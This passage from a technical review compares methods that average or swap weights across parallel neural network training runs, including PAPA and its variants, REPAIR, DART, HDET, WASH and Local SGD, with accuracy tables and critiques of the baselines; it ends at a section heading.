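
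An ensemble of the ten PAPA-trained ResNet-18s scored 82.2% on CIFAR-100, and their merged model scored 82.1%, so merging loses almost no accuracy. Both fall about two points short of the independent ensemble, so that gap arises during training, when the pull makes the networks more alike.

The fine-tuning gains are much smaller, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 points, and repeated runs varied by 0.1 to 0.5 points. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights already average well, so pulling them toward their mean helps little. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues used a much weaker pull for fine-tuning, giving $\alpha$ as 0.9995 in one place and 0.999 in another, and concluded that PAPA was unnecessary when ordinary soups work.

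The CIFAR figures are means of three runs, but the ImageNet gain of 1.6 points comes from one run. Fournier and colleagues later reran PAPA three times per setting as a comparison for their own method, using the same training recipe. Their CIFAR results agree closely with the original ones. On CIFAR-100, merging ten PAPA-trained ResNet-18s gave 82.15% (standard deviation 0.14), and the best independent network scored 80.61%. The VGG-16 figures were 79.64% and 77.83%. On ImageNet they could not reproduce the original baseline, because their parallel set-up differed, and they reported no accuracy for a merged PAPA model.

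In their reruns, merging three ResNet-18s gave 81.53% accuracy, so going from three networks to ten added only 0.6 points for more than three times the compute. Ensembles of independent networks gained more than twice as much from the same increase. Varied augmentations raised accuracy for merged and independent networks alike, but PAPA's advantage did not depend on them. Without augmentation, when the networks differed only in their random starts and data order, ten merged ResNet-18s scored 78.44%, compared with 76.80% for the best independent one. This gain of 1.6 points is about the same as with augmentation.

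Small PAPA populations also compared well with a much larger population trained by another method. Cui and colleagues' evolutionary SGD, published in 2018, alternates ordinary training with a genetic algorithm that combines networks, adds random changes and discards the weakest. Its 128 ResNet-20s averaged 92.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues copied the published training set-up as far as they could and averaged 92.57% with three PAPA networks and 93.00% with ten. The networks they trained independently averaged between 91.4% and 91.6%.

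### The same compute spent on one network

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared a population of ten networks, each trained on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs, with a single network trained for 3,000 epochs, which takes the same amount of compute. They drew new augmentation settings for every batch when training the single network, so that its training data was as varied as the population's.

| Network | Augmentation | One network, 3,000 epochs | PAPA, 10 networks, 300 epochs |
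|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | none | 74.15 | 76.04 |
| VGG-16 | random | 77.44 | 79.36 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 78.23 | 78.11 |
| ResNet-18 | random | 79.88 | 82.06 |

PAPA beat the long run by about two points in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, ResNet-18 without augmentation, the long run was 0.12 points ahead. That is effectively a tie, since the long runs varied by 0.6 points and PAPA's figures without augmentation come from one run each.

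The result is good evidence that ten averaged networks can beat one long run, but this long run was a weak baseline. With augmentation, a ResNet-18 trained for 3,000 epochs reached 79.88% accuracy, slightly less than the 80.2% that the best of the ten networks reached in 300 epochs. The same happened with VGG-16. So training ten times longer did not improve the single network. A fair comparison would require tuning the long run's length, weight decay and augmentation together, and the paper reports no such tuning for this test.

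The paper also does not mention using an EMA or SWA for the long run, although either would have added very little compute. Elsewhere in the paper, SWA raised the mean accuracy of independent ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 from 79.35% to 80.77%. If SWA had helped the long run as much, PAPA's lead with augmentation would have shrunk from 2.2 points to about 0.8. That estimate uses a result from a different schedule, and PAPA might have gained from SWA as well. Still, averaging across runs should be tested against averaging within one run, and this comparison does not do that.

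The ImageNet experiments included no equal-compute run, although training three networks for 90 epochs takes as much compute as training one for 270. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues note that earlier recipes had reached similar accuracy with long training or large batches. One of those recipes took 100 epochs with batches of 2,048 images. PAPA's result is impressive for a simple recipe with batches of 256, but it doesn't show that training a population is the best use of the compute.

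PAPA's clearest advantage is elapsed time. Ten machines can train ten networks at once, whereas a single network's 3,000 epochs must run one after another. The drawback is communication, since all the networks must share all their weights every 10 steps. The original experiments avoided that problem by training each population on a single GPU.

### How strong the pull should be, and how often

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues trained five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with 22 combinations of pull strength and interval, this time with a learning rate that fell in steps. The results are easiest to read by pull per step, which is $(1-\alpha)$ divided by the number of steps between pulls. The default, $\alpha = 0.99$ every 10 steps, gives a pull of 0.001 per step. The table shows the merged model's test accuracy, and a dash marks a combination that was not tested.

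| Pull per step | Pull every step | Every 10 steps | Every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 0.0002 | – | – | 71.12 |
| 0.0005 | 79.76 | 80.20 | – |
| 0.001 | 79.82 | 79.99 | 79.57 |
| 0.002 | – | – | 79.94 |
| 0.005 | 79.67 | 79.18 | – |
| 0.01 | 78.53 | 78.83 | 78.83 |

The method fails when the pull is too weak. At 0.0001 per step, the merged model performed at chance, whether the pulls were tiny and constant or larger and rare. At 0.0002 it lost several points, and at 0.0005 and above the method worked. Whether the networks stay in one basin depends on the total pull over time, and the interval between pulls makes little difference.

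Pulling too strongly does much less damage than pulling too weakly. All the stronger settings in the experiment, up to replacing 90% of each network with the mean at every step, gave between 78.5% and 79.2%. A stronger pull is therefore the safer choice when the right strength is uncertain.

The best value within the working range is much less certain, because each setting had only one run. A separate run of default PAPA scored 80.30%, while the run in the table with apparently identical settings scored 79.99%. The paper does not explain this 0.31-point difference, which is as large as most of the differences between neighbouring settings.

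The gains in this experiment were also smaller than in the main results. The best of five independent networks scored 79.73%, and only five of the 22 settings produced a merged model above that. Before merging, the PAPA networks were often worse than the independent ones, which averaged 79.35%. Even with the weakest pulls, the PAPA networks averaged only 78.1% to 78.4%. These pulls were too weak to keep the networks together, so it is odd that they would lower average accuracy by about a point. The two sets of runs may have differed in some other way.

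Starting all five networks from the same weights gave 80.37%, compared with 80.30% from different random weights, so PAPA works about equally well either way. Using activation matching to put the networks' units in the same order lowered the result slightly, to 79.78%. The regular pulls seem to align the units on their own. Adding random noise to the weights, as a genetic algorithm does, had no noticeable effect.

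### Pulls compared with averaged gradients

If the pull at every step is strong enough, the networks become identical and train as one network on the average of their gradients. This is the standard way to train on several machines, and it has the same effect as using a batch several times as large. It is also the natural control for experiments with a gentle pull.

In the one-weight example, the loss is a parabola and the gradient is proportional to the weight, so the average of the members' gradients equals the gradient at their mean, plus averaged noise. The pulls do not move the mean. The merged model therefore follows the same path at every pull strength, including zero, and a single run with batches $p$ times larger would follow that path too. If gentle pulls do better than averaged gradients in a real network, the reason must lie in how its loss differs from a parabola.

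Dimlioglu and Choromanska (2025) made this comparison with ResNet-18s in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning*. The workers started from the same weights and split the data, so a group used roughly as much compute as one ordinary run. The figures are test errors in per cent, averaged over three runs. The method in the last row also pushes the workers apart.

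| Method | CIFAR-10, 4 workers | CIFAR-10, 8 workers | CIFAR-100, 4 workers | CIFAR-100, 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients | 4.33 | 4.67 | 21.29 | 21.26 |
| Pull toward the mean | 4.24 | 4.31 | 21.19 | 21.44 |
| Elastic averaging | 4.19 | 4.21 | 21.04 | 21.42 |
| Pull plus push | 3.93 | 3.98 | 20.59 | 20.77 |

On CIFAR-100, the two pulling methods performed about as well as averaging gradients, and the differences were no larger than the spread between repeated runs. They did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, most clearly with eight workers. Elastic averaging was slightly better than a direct pull toward the mean in every column, but never by a convincing margin. These results suggest that extra compute accounts for much of PAPA's larger gains, since each PAPA network makes as many passes over the full dataset as an ordinary run.

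Dimlioglu and Choromanska attributed the small benefit to the workers converging to nearly the same weights late in training, which left almost no differences between them to average out. This happened at every pull strength they tried, from closing 0.01% of the distance to the mean each time to closing 5%.

The one-weight model suggests why a weaker pull does not solve this. In a direction where the loss is flat, only noise separates the workers, and the noise in each step is proportional to the learning rate. If the pull is constant, the typical distance between workers is eventually proportional to the learning rate as well, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate shrinks it tenfold. With PAPA's rule, the distance is eventually proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so the same cut shrinks it only about threefold and takes longer to do so.

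PAPA's rule delays the collapse but does not remove its cause. Fournier and colleagues tracked five networks on CIFAR-100, which moved apart at first and then came back together. The researchers think this was mainly because of weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. PAPA kept its networks about as close together as did a variant that replaces them all with their average every few epochs.

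Dimlioglu and Choromanska's solution is to follow each pull with a push, in which every worker takes a step of fixed length $\lambda$ directly away from the mean. A pull closes a fixed fraction of the distance and a push adds a fixed amount, so the two balance at one distance. With a pull of 10% and $\lambda=0.5$, that distance is 5, because a tenth of 5 is 0.5. In training, the workers' distance from the mean did settle at about 5. Early on, the noise of training was enough to keep the workers apart, and the push became the main thing separating them only as the learning rate fell.

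The push lowered the error in all four columns, by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with the pulling methods and by 0.4 to 0.7 points compared with averaged gradients. The error of a larger network, a PyramidNet trained on CIFAR-100 with four workers, fell from 19.18% with averaged gradients to 16.87%. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it fell from 23.83% to 23.07%. The researchers chose among five push strengths on CIFAR, which may explain a little of the smaller gains but hardly any of the PyramidNet's.

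The push has not been tested in PAPA's setting, where networks start from different random weights and each trains on all the data. PAPA's networks need a strong pull early in training to reach a common basin, but the same pull may later limit their ensemble accuracy. A push that acts mostly at the end of training might recover some of the lost variety, if it did not drive the networks out of their shared basin.

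## Replacing or swapping weights across parallel runs

PAPA's networks exchange all their weights every 10 steps, which is a burden when they train on separate machines. In the tests of pull strength, the interval between pulls made little difference as long as the total pull was strong enough. This suggests that each network could instead be replaced, at longer intervals, with an average of several networks. Another option is to move a few individual weights between networks during training and average the networks only at the end.

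### Replacing whole networks

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested two variants of PAPA that replace networks outright. In PAPA-all, every network becomes a copy of the population mean every few epochs. In PAPA-2, each network becomes the mean of two randomly chosen members, with a new pair drawn for each network.

A single PAPA-all replacement has roughly the same effect as PAPA's pulls toward the mean over about five CIFAR epochs. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues replaced the networks with their average every 5 to 10 epochs when training on CIFAR from scratch, every 20 when fine-tuning, and every epoch on ImageNet.

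PAPA-2 keeps more variety. If three networks have the weights 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7, PAPA-all sets all of them to 1.3, while PAPA-2 sets each to 1.1, 1.35 or 1.45. For $p$ networks, the average squared distance from the old mean falls to

$$\frac{p-2}{2(p-1)}$$

of its previous value, which is a quarter for three networks and 44% for ten. The cost is that the population mean can jump at each replacement, because the random draws may favour some networks over others.

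The table shows the test accuracy, in per cent, of the merged models. The populations have ten networks on CIFAR and three on ImageNet, all trained from scratch with varied augmentations.

| Dataset and network | Best independent network | PAPA | PAPA-all | PAPA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 94.1 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 77.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
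| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.8 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 77.8 |

Both variants beat the best independent network in every row, but PAPA beat them both. In fine-tuning, the three methods were within about 0.3 points of each other.

The gains mostly disappeared in a test outside classification, in which eight networks labelled the pixels of overhead photographs by land cover. The independent networks averaged 76.22 on a 100-point accuracy score, compared with 76.23 for the merged PAPA-all model and 76.45 for the merged PAPA-2 model. With varied augmentations, PAPA-all gained about half a point and PAPA-2 gained nothing.

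Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also combined PAPA-all, which averages weights across runs, with SWA, which averages them within each run. On CIFAR-100, five independent ResNet-18s trained with SWA had a mean accuracy of 80.77%, and five trained with both methods had a mean of 81.88%. Each figure comes from whichever of several learning-rate settings scored best on the test set. The 1.1-point gain is good evidence that the two kinds of averaging are not interchangeable, although producing one merged model this way takes five times the compute of a single SWA run.

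### Rescaling the averaged network

Replacement is riskier than a gentle pull, because the networks drift apart for thousands of steps and then have to survive a complete average. The shrinking of signals that affects merged pairs also gets worse with more networks. For $p$ networks whose corresponding units have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, averaging leaves a share of

$$\frac{1+(p-1)\rho}{p}$$

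of the variance in the first layer. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found a typical correlation of about 0.4 between the units of two independently trained networks after matching. Averaging two such networks leaves 70% of the variance, and averaging ten would leave 46%. In a 35-layer network averaged from a matched pair, the last layers' signals hardly varied from one input to another, so the network could barely tell the inputs apart.

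REPAIR restores the signals in four steps:

1. Measure the mean and standard deviation of each unit's signal in the original networks, and average them across networks to get target values $m$ and $s$.
2. Run some training data through the averaged network and record its own values, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, for the same unit.
3. Multiply the unit's incoming weights by $s/\sigma$.
4. Change its offset $a$ to $m+\tfrac{s}{\sigma}(a-\mu)$.

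With two networks and a correlation of 0.4, $\sigma$ is about 0.84 times the target, so the correction increases the weights by about 20%. It needs no gradients, and about 5,000 examples are enough. When a network has batch normalisation after every convolution (a layer that processes local image patches), correcting only the convolutions' outputs is equivalent to recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics, as SWA does.

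Jordan and colleagues tested REPAIR on the midpoint between two matched ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The correction raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the original networks' 95.5%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised the midpoint's accuracy from below 1% to 56.5%, but that is still far too low to be useful.

The amount of repair needed depends on the type of normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the signals for each input, even at test time, which probably stops the shrinkage from compounding. With ResNet-20s eight times the usual width, the uncorrected midpoint scored 90.3% with layer normalisation and 32.3% with batch normalisation. REPAIR raised these scores to 93.2% and 94.4%.

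Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues extended REPAIR from two networks to $p$ and applied it at every replacement in the CIFAR experiments, using five batches of images and without matching units. REPAIR prevented large losses of accuracy in the first few epochs and did little afterwards. That makes sense for PAPA-all, because the first replacement turns networks with different random starts into copies of one network, which then have only a few epochs between replacements to drift apart.

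### How often to replace, and how completely

The next table gives the merged model's accuracy in per cent. The results come from the same experiments as the tests of pull strength, with five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100.

| Replacement interval | PAPA-all | PAPA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every epoch | 80.16 | 79.87 |
| Every 5 epochs | 80.52 | 80.57 |
| Every 10 epochs | 80.90 | 80.18 |

Default PAPA scored 80.30%, and the best independent network scored 79.73%. PAPA-all improved as replacement became rarer, and with a 10-epoch interval it beat every version of PAPA in these experiments. But each figure comes from one run, and two runs of default PAPA differed by 0.31 points, so only the poor result from replacing weights every epoch, which appears in both columns, looks at all reliable.

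Dropping REPAIR lowered the accuracy of PAPA-all's merged model from 80.52% to 79.71%, but lowered that of PAPA-2's only from 80.57% to 80.49%. Matching the networks' units before averaging made PAPA-all worse, with an accuracy of 79.31%.

Partial replacement can fail sharply as one member's share of the weights grows. In one variant, each new network combined half of one member's weights with half of the average of the other four members' weights, and the merged model scored 80.12%. When the single member's share rose to three quarters, the merged model scored only 29.70%.

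If that first member is the network's own previous version, as seems likely, the two variants keep 37.5% and 69% of the distance from the mean every five epochs. Over those 3,905 steps, this equals pulls of about 0.00025 and 0.0001 per step. PAPA broke down in the same range, with its merged model performing at chance at 0.0001 and well at 0.0005. PAPA-2 does not fit this pattern, because its merged model worked even though replacement every 10 epochs shrinks the spread about as slowly as in the variant that failed.

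PAPA-2 resembles a genetic algorithm without selection. Adding selection, so that more accurate networks became parents more often and the best survived unchanged, reduced the merged model's accuracy to 1%. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues think selection splits the population into clusters, because networks that are seldom averaged together become less similar.

### DART: replacement at the cost of one run

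*DART* (Diversify-Aggregate-Repeat Training; Jain, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) presented almost the same method as PAPA-all a month earlier. In its 600-epoch CIFAR runs, one network trains on a mixture of three augmentations for the first 300 epochs, then splits into three branches that each specialise in one of them. Every 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, or 50 on CIFAR-100, the method replaces each branch's weights with the average of all three.

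Each DART branch trains on a third of the images per epoch, so the three together use about as much compute as one ordinary 600-epoch run. Jain and colleagues compared DART with a single network trained on the same mixture of augmentations, using an EMA and the best of three training lengths. This is a stricter test than comparing ten full-length PAPA networks with a single network.

DART's gains were smaller than PAPA's. On CIFAR-100, DART raised a WideResNet's accuracy from 85.57% to 86.46% and a ResNet-18's from 82.25% to 82.89%. On CIFAR-10, the two networks gained 0.27 and 0.06 points. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 improved from 79.06% to 79.20% with a different augmentation in each branch, and from 78.55% to 78.96% when all branches used the same one.

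On CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet, DART beat the EMA even when all branches shared the same augmentation, by 0.6 to 1.8 points depending on the augmentation. With the full mixture in every branch, it scored 86.13%, only 0.3 points less than with specialised branches.

Accuracy was stable for intervals of 10 to 80 epochs. In a separate test, the branches split after 50 epochs and trained at a high constant learning rate before their weights were averaged once. The later the averaging, the worse the averaged network performed, and by epoch 500 it was useless.

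Jain and colleagues also tested DART on DomainBed, a benchmark that trains a classifier on several kinds of images, such as photographs and sketches, and tests it on a kind it has not seen. DART started its branches from a network pretrained on ImageNet and averaged their weights every 1,000 steps. Mean accuracy over five datasets was 63.3% for the baseline and 66.1% for DART. When both also used SWAD, a method that averages weights within one run, the figures were 66.9% and 67.9%. DART used more compute than the baselines, but on one dataset Jain and colleagues trained the SWAD baseline for longer and found that it stopped improving early.

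Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tried to reproduce DART with three ResNet-18s trained for 600 epochs. Jain and colleagues had released no code for these experiments, so the EMA's decay and the augmentation strength are guesses. All figures are test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PAPA | 97.15 (0.09) | 82.45 (0.16) |
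| PAPA-all | 97.10 (0.15) | 82.59 (0.24) |
| PAPA-all without REPAIR | 97.20 (0.06) | 82.29 (0.42) |
| The same, averaging only from epoch 300 | 97.12 (0.09) | 82.26 (0.18) |
| The same, averaging every 40 or 50 epochs (DART) | 97.12 (0.13) | 82.30 (0.19) |

The differences are at most a third of a point and mostly within the spread between repeated runs, so the two methods are nearly the same in accuracy. REPAIR, an early start and frequent averaging make little difference in this setting. The experiment is less informative about how much compute DART saves. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues list the differences between the methods but do not mention that DART's branches divide the data. If each network in the replication trained on all the data, the replication used about three times DART's compute.

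### Different learning rates for different workers

DART and PAPA keep networks different by varying the training images. *Scalable Hyperparameter-Divergent Ensemble Training with Automatic Learning Rate Exploration for Large Models* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies the learning rate instead. Its method, HDET, trained a news-feed ranking model at LinkedIn on eight GPUs. The GPUs share every gradient, as in ordinary parallel training, but their learning rates range from 0.0008 to 0.001. Every 1,000 steps, HDET replaces all eight copies of the model with their average, which adds about 0.1% to the training time. A controller then shifts the shared learning-rate schedule towards the rates that produced lower losses.

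HDET reached a training loss of 3.277, compared with 3.294 for ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.0001. Training used each example once, so the training loss is a fairly good measure of performance on new data. Ordinary training at 0.0009, the average of HDET's learning rates, collapsed after about 18,000 steps.

It is not clear why averaging would prevent that. Copies that start a round together and share every gradient move along the same path and differ only in how far they get. Their average is where a copy with the middle learning rate would have ended up. The method differs from ordinary training at that rate only because the copies compute their gradients slightly ahead of or behind that point. Cheng and colleagues report no run at a rate between 0.0001 and 0.0009, so a better-tuned ordinary run might have closed the small gap.

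### Swapping single weights

Fournier and colleagues presented WASH at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop. WASH trains several networks separately from the same starting weights. After each training step, it picks a small random share of the weight positions and, at each one, randomly shuffles the values among the networks. When training ends, it takes a plain average of all the networks' weights.

Suppose again that three networks have the weights 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 at some position. A shuffle might change them to 1.7, 1.0 and 1.2. Because this only reorders the numbers, the mean is still 1.3 and the squared distances from it still add up to 0.26. A single PAPA pull with $\alpha=0.99$ lowers that sum to 0.255.

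On average over many shuffles, though, a shuffled network receives each of the three values equally often, so its expected new weight is 1.3. If the chance of a shuffle is $p$, the expected weight of network $n$ after one step is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_n]=(1-p)\,\theta_n+p\,\bar\theta .$$

With $p=0.01$, the three networks' expected weights after a shuffle are 1.003, 1.201 and 1.696, the same as after PAPA's pull. WASH therefore has the same effect in expectation as a pull toward the mean, but each shuffle leaves the consensus distance, the networks' overall distance from the population mean, unchanged.

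Even so, Fournier and colleagues found that WASH networks stayed closer together during training than independent ones, though further apart than PAPA's. Shuffling can turn a difference that doesn't affect the loss into one that raises it, which training then removes. For example, take a model with two weights and the loss $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)^2$. Networks at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ both have zero loss and zero gradient, so training leaves them where they are. If they swap their second weights, they move to $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which are just as far from their mean but have a loss of 2. Gradient descent then takes both to $(0,0)$.

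Fournier and colleagues argue that shuffling also helps networks find better solutions, and illustrate this by training two points on a landscape with a global minimum at $(10,10)$ and local minima at $(3,8)$ and $(8,3)$. Independent training left the points in separate local minima, PAPA took both to the same local minimum, and WASH took both to the global one. But the landscape favours shuffling, because swapping one coordinate between points at the two local minima moves one of them to $(8,8)$, close to the global minimum.

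The chance of a shuffle is highest in the first layer and falls linearly to zero in the last. On CIFAR, the first-layer chance was 0.001 per step, the same strength as PAPA's default pull. Shuffling later layers more instead lowered accuracy for five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 from 82.15% to 81.37%.

Like the pull in PAPA, shuffling has a sharp threshold. If the networks shuffle too rarely, their average is no better than an average of independent runs, but a little more shuffling makes it as accurate as the ensemble. Past the threshold, more shuffling lowers accuracy only slightly, even when the networks shuffle their first-layer weights at every step.

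### WASH compared with PAPA

SGD with momentum also stores a running sum of recent gradients for every weight. In basic WASH, this sum stays in place when a weight moves to another network. A variant, WASH+Opt, moves the sum too, which doubles the communication. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, and its last three columns are for merged models.

| Dataset, network and augmentation | Networks | Independent ensemble | PAPA | WASH | WASH+Opt |
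|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, varied | 10 | 97.59 | 97.34 | 97.28 | 97.16 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16, varied | 10 | 82.24 | 79.64 | 79.70 | 79.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, varied | 3 | 82.84 | 81.53 | 81.90 | 82.08 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, varied | 10 | 84.18 | 82.15 | 82.31 | 82.18 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, none | 3 | 79.54 | 77.86 | 78.76 | 78.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, none | 10 | 80.55 | 78.44 | 79.43 | 79.19 |
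| ImageNet, ResNet-50, varied | 3 | 76.16 | – | 74.34 | 74.18 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, varied | 5 | 76.68 | – | 74.59 | 74.39 |

With varied augmentations, WASH and PAPA perform almost equally on CIFAR. Without augmentation, WASH is about a point better for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, closing roughly half the gap between PAPA and the independent ensemble. Moving the momentum along with the weights made no consistent difference.

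The ImageNet results are much weaker, with the merged WASH models beating the best independent network by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The original table has an unexplained asterisk in place of the merged PAPA result. It probably marks a result that Fournier and colleagues considered unusable, since they could not reproduce PAPA's baseline. PAPA's ensembles scored 75.62% with three networks and 75.80% with five, each 1.2 points above the WASH ensemble of the same size. PAPA's networks may have been too far apart to merge in this set-up, but without the missing figures it is unclear which method gives the better single network on ImageNet.

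WASH's main advantage is meant to be that it communicates little. On CIFAR, it sends 200 times less data than PAPA. On ImageNet, Fournier and colleagues had to raise the first layer's shuffle probability from 0.001 to 0.05, which reduced the saving to a factor of four. PAPA-all communicates even less than WASH, but they left it out of the accuracy comparison because its results are generally worse than PAPA's. The shares below are the average fraction of its weights that each network exchanges per training step. PAPA-all replaces the networks every five epochs on CIFAR and every epoch on ImageNet.

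| Method | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PAPA | 10% | 10% |
| WASH+Opt | 0.1% | 5% |
| WASH | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| PAPA-all | 0.026% | 0.02% |

On CIFAR-100, WASH seems worth the slightly higher communication, since its ten merged ResNet-18s scored 82.31%, compared with 81.8% for PAPA-all. On ImageNet, PAPA-all gained 0.9 points over the best independent network with less than a hundredth of WASH's communication, but that gain comes from a single run with a different baseline.

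## Local SGD: workers that train apart and average periodically

DART and PAPA-all replace networks with their average to obtain a better network, while local SGD uses nearly the same procedure to reduce communication between workers. The workers divide the dataset, as DART's branches do, so together they need about as much compute as one ordinary run. Any gain in test accuracy therefore can't come from extra computation.

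### Averaging weights instead of gradients

Ordinary training on $K$ workers averages their gradients at every step, which keeps their copies of the model identical. Exchanging the gradients can take longer than computing them.

Local SGD exchanges weights less often. Each round has three steps:

1. Every worker starts from the same shared weights.
2. Each worker takes $H$ ordinary steps on its own batches, without communicating.
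3. The mean of the $K$ resulting sets of weights becomes the new shared weights.

With $H=1$, Local SGD is the same as averaging gradients, because the mean of $\theta-\eta g_k$ over the workers is $\theta$ minus $\eta$ times the mean gradient. If $H$ is the length of the whole run, the workers average their weights only once, at the end, which usually fails when deep networks have shared only their initial weights. In *Trade-offs of Local SGD at Scale*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Frankle and colleagues (2021) found that, on an ordinary network connection, averaging every 4 steps made training about 1.75 times as fast with 32 workers, and averaging every 8 steps made it about twice as fast with 64.

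Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that rare averaging need not slow learning on smooth, bowl-shaped (strongly convex) losses. After $K$ workers each take $T$ steps with batches of $b$ examples, the error falls in proportion to $1/(KTb)$, as it does when workers average gradients at every step, provided the number of steps between averages, $H$, is at most of order $\sqrt{T/(Kb)}$. Ignoring constants, 16 workers that each take a million steps on single examples could average every 250 steps.

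### When local steps slow convergence

With the same communication and compute as Local SGD, workers could instead run large-batch SGD, computing all $KH$ gradients of a round at the same point and taking one low-noise step. Local steps seem clearly better because, as *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) points out, with noiseless gradients Local SGD makes $HR$ updates over $R$ rounds, while large-batch SGD makes only $R$.

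Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2020), in *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?*, showed that this intuition holds only sometimes. For quadratic losses, Local SGD has the better worst-case guarantee. For general convex losses, with all constants set to 1, the guarantees are

$$\text{large batch: }\ \frac1R+\frac1{\sqrt{KHR}},\qquad \text{Local SGD: }\ \frac{1}{H^{1/3}R^{2/3}}+\frac1{\sqrt{KHR}} .$$

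The second term comes from the limited number of examples and is the same for both. The first term is smaller for Local SGD when $H$ is larger than $R$. Woodworth and colleagues constructed a loss on which Local SGD's first term can't fall below about $1/(HR)^{2/3}$ at any fixed learning rate, which is worse than large-batch SGD's $1/R$ when $H$ is below $\sqrt R$. With 10,000 rounds, Local SGD can therefore do worse than large-batch SGD whenever the workers take fewer than about 100 steps per round. It can even do worse than a method in which each worker computes one gradient per round and then waits. In a test with logistic regression, Local SGD did worse than large-batch SGD with 5 local steps and far better with 200.

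The cause is a bias that appears when the loss curves differently on the two sides of its minimum. Suppose a one-weight loss is $x^2$ for negative $x$ and $2x^2$ for positive $x$, the gradient noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the learning rate is 0.1, and a very large number of workers start at the minimum. If they average their gradients at every step, the noise cancels and they stay at 0. If they take local steps, the first one puts half of them at 0.1 and half at −0.1. In the second step, the gradient moves the workers on the steeper side back by 0.04 and those on the flatter side back by 0.02. The noise in this step cancels in the mean, but the unequal moves shift the mean to −0.01, on the flatter side.

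On a convex problem, that displacement is an error. *On the Choice of Learning Rate for Local SGD* notes that the bias depends on the learning rate, so raising the rate, the usual way to speed up training with averaged gradients, makes Local SGD worse. But a neural network has many minima with about the same training loss, and a steady push towards the flatter ones could be useful.

### The dispute over test accuracy

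Lin, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD*, first reported that local steps can improve test accuracy. They were trying to help networks trained with large batches, which often fit the training data as well as those trained with small batches but do worse on new images. Their method, Post-local SGD, averages gradients until the learning rate first drops, halfway through training, then switches to Local SGD. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last two columns use 16 workers with 128 images each.

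| Dataset and network | Averaged gradients, batch of 256 | Averaged gradients, batch of 2,048 | Post-local SGD, $H=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 92.63 | 92.48 | 93.02 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40-12 | 94.41 | 94.36 | 94.58 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.89 | 95.43 | 95.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 68.84 | 68.17 | 69.38 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40-12 | 74.85 | 74.08 | 75.03 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 79.78 | 79.31 | 80.65 |

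Post-local SGD beat the large-batch runs by 0.2 to 1.3 points and the small-batch runs in five of the six rows. The CIFAR-10 gains are about the size of the variation between runs, but the CIFAR-100 gains are clearer.

Less frequent communication alone did not produce the gain. In another CIFAR-10 test with 16 workers, Lin and colleagues kept averaging gradients but increased the batch eightfold at the first learning-rate drop, which needs as little communication as taking eight local steps between averages. Accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 92.9% for Post-local SGD. Using Local SGD from the start also gave 92.0%.

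On ImageNet, the improvement was smaller. With batches of 4,096 images, a ResNet-50 reached 76.18% accuracy with Post-local SGD and 75.87% with averaged gradients. With batches of 8,192, the scores were 75.65% and 75.64%. The method helped more with batches of 16,384 and LARS, an optimiser designed for large batches, raising accuracy from 74.52% to 75.23%.

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues then tested the method on ImageNet with two ResNets, using more than 47,000 GPU-hours. Local SGD lost accuracy as they added workers or local steps, and the drop in accuracy depended mainly on the product $K\times H$. Switching to Local SGD at the first learning-rate drop, at epoch 30 of 90, recovered some of that accuracy but still did worse than averaging gradients. Switching later worked better, and switching after the second drop could beat gradient averaging. With a cosine learning-rate schedule, accuracy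 rose fairly steadily as they moved the switch later.

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues found that training error rose and validation error fell just after the switch to Local SGD, but the advantage later disappeared. They concluded that local steps regularise the network only in the short term, so the switch should come late. They also suspected that the size of the task mattered, because switching at the first learning-rate drop did help on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset of low-resolution images. Adding momentum to the averaging step raised accuracy in every setting they tried, but it did not fully close the gap with gradient averaging.

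### Small learning rates, long training and a tuned $H$

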